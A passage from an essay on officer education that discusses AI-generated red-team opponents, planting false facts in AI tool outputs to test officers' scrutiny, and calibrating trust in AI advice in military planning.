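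A red team plays the enemy or attacks its own side's plan to find the weak points. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, propose AI-generated opponents that adapt as officers play. They argue that scripted exercises reward officers for recognising the exercise's pattern, and that good human red teams need many experienced people. Their approach is a proposal, like Wilcox and Metcalf's advice to "break models in training" before planners use them in operations.

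An AI opponent could be as predictable as a scripted one. An article in War on the Rocks compares a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which you can't detect by weighing the steak a hundred times. A captain who beats the same model in fifty games may have learned only that model's habits. Schools should therefore rotate officers through several models and human opponents, and grade them against an opponent they haven't faced.

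### How such training goes wrong

If every AI document in a course has errors, students soon learn to expect them, and finding them shows only that students can search when told to. Planted errors are also probably far more common than real ones. Three wrong recommendations in ten keep people alert, but the airport-style searches described earlier suggest that people miss many more errors when errors are rare. Some exercises should have no errors, and some should hide one or two among a hundred routine items. Schools can tell students at the start of the year that some sessions will include planted errors, without saying which.

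A river crossing is hard to score because it has several good answers. If instructors accept only their own plan, they mark sound alternatives as mistakes and teach officers to guess what the instructor wants. One solution is to plant a false fact in an open problem. The tool might say that a bridge can carry 70 tonnes when the engineer's report says 40. Instructors can then score whether the staff caught the error and still let them choose their own plan. Judges who don't know which staffs used AI can rate the plans against standards written beforehand.

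Instructors can also reward distrust without meaning to, because spotting a system's error gives an officer something to talk about in the discussion afterwards, while accepting sound advice looks like doing nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people document their reasons when they agree with a system as well as when they disagree, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements. In class, an instructor could praise a major who checked a surprising recommendation, found it right and followed it. Marks should take into account both following bad advice and rejecting good advice.

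Finally, the classroom tool may differ from the one officers use in service. The Marine captains' tools had to run on free accounts with unclassified data, and the DASH experiments used unclassified imitations of real networks. An officer who learns to question a chatbot may not question a yellow box on a Maven screen, which comes with no reasoning to dispute. *Black Box Warfare* reduced this problem by using a replica of a real targeting tool. A school that cannot build a replica could run the last test at the officer's next unit, using the unit's own software and exercise data isolated from real operations.
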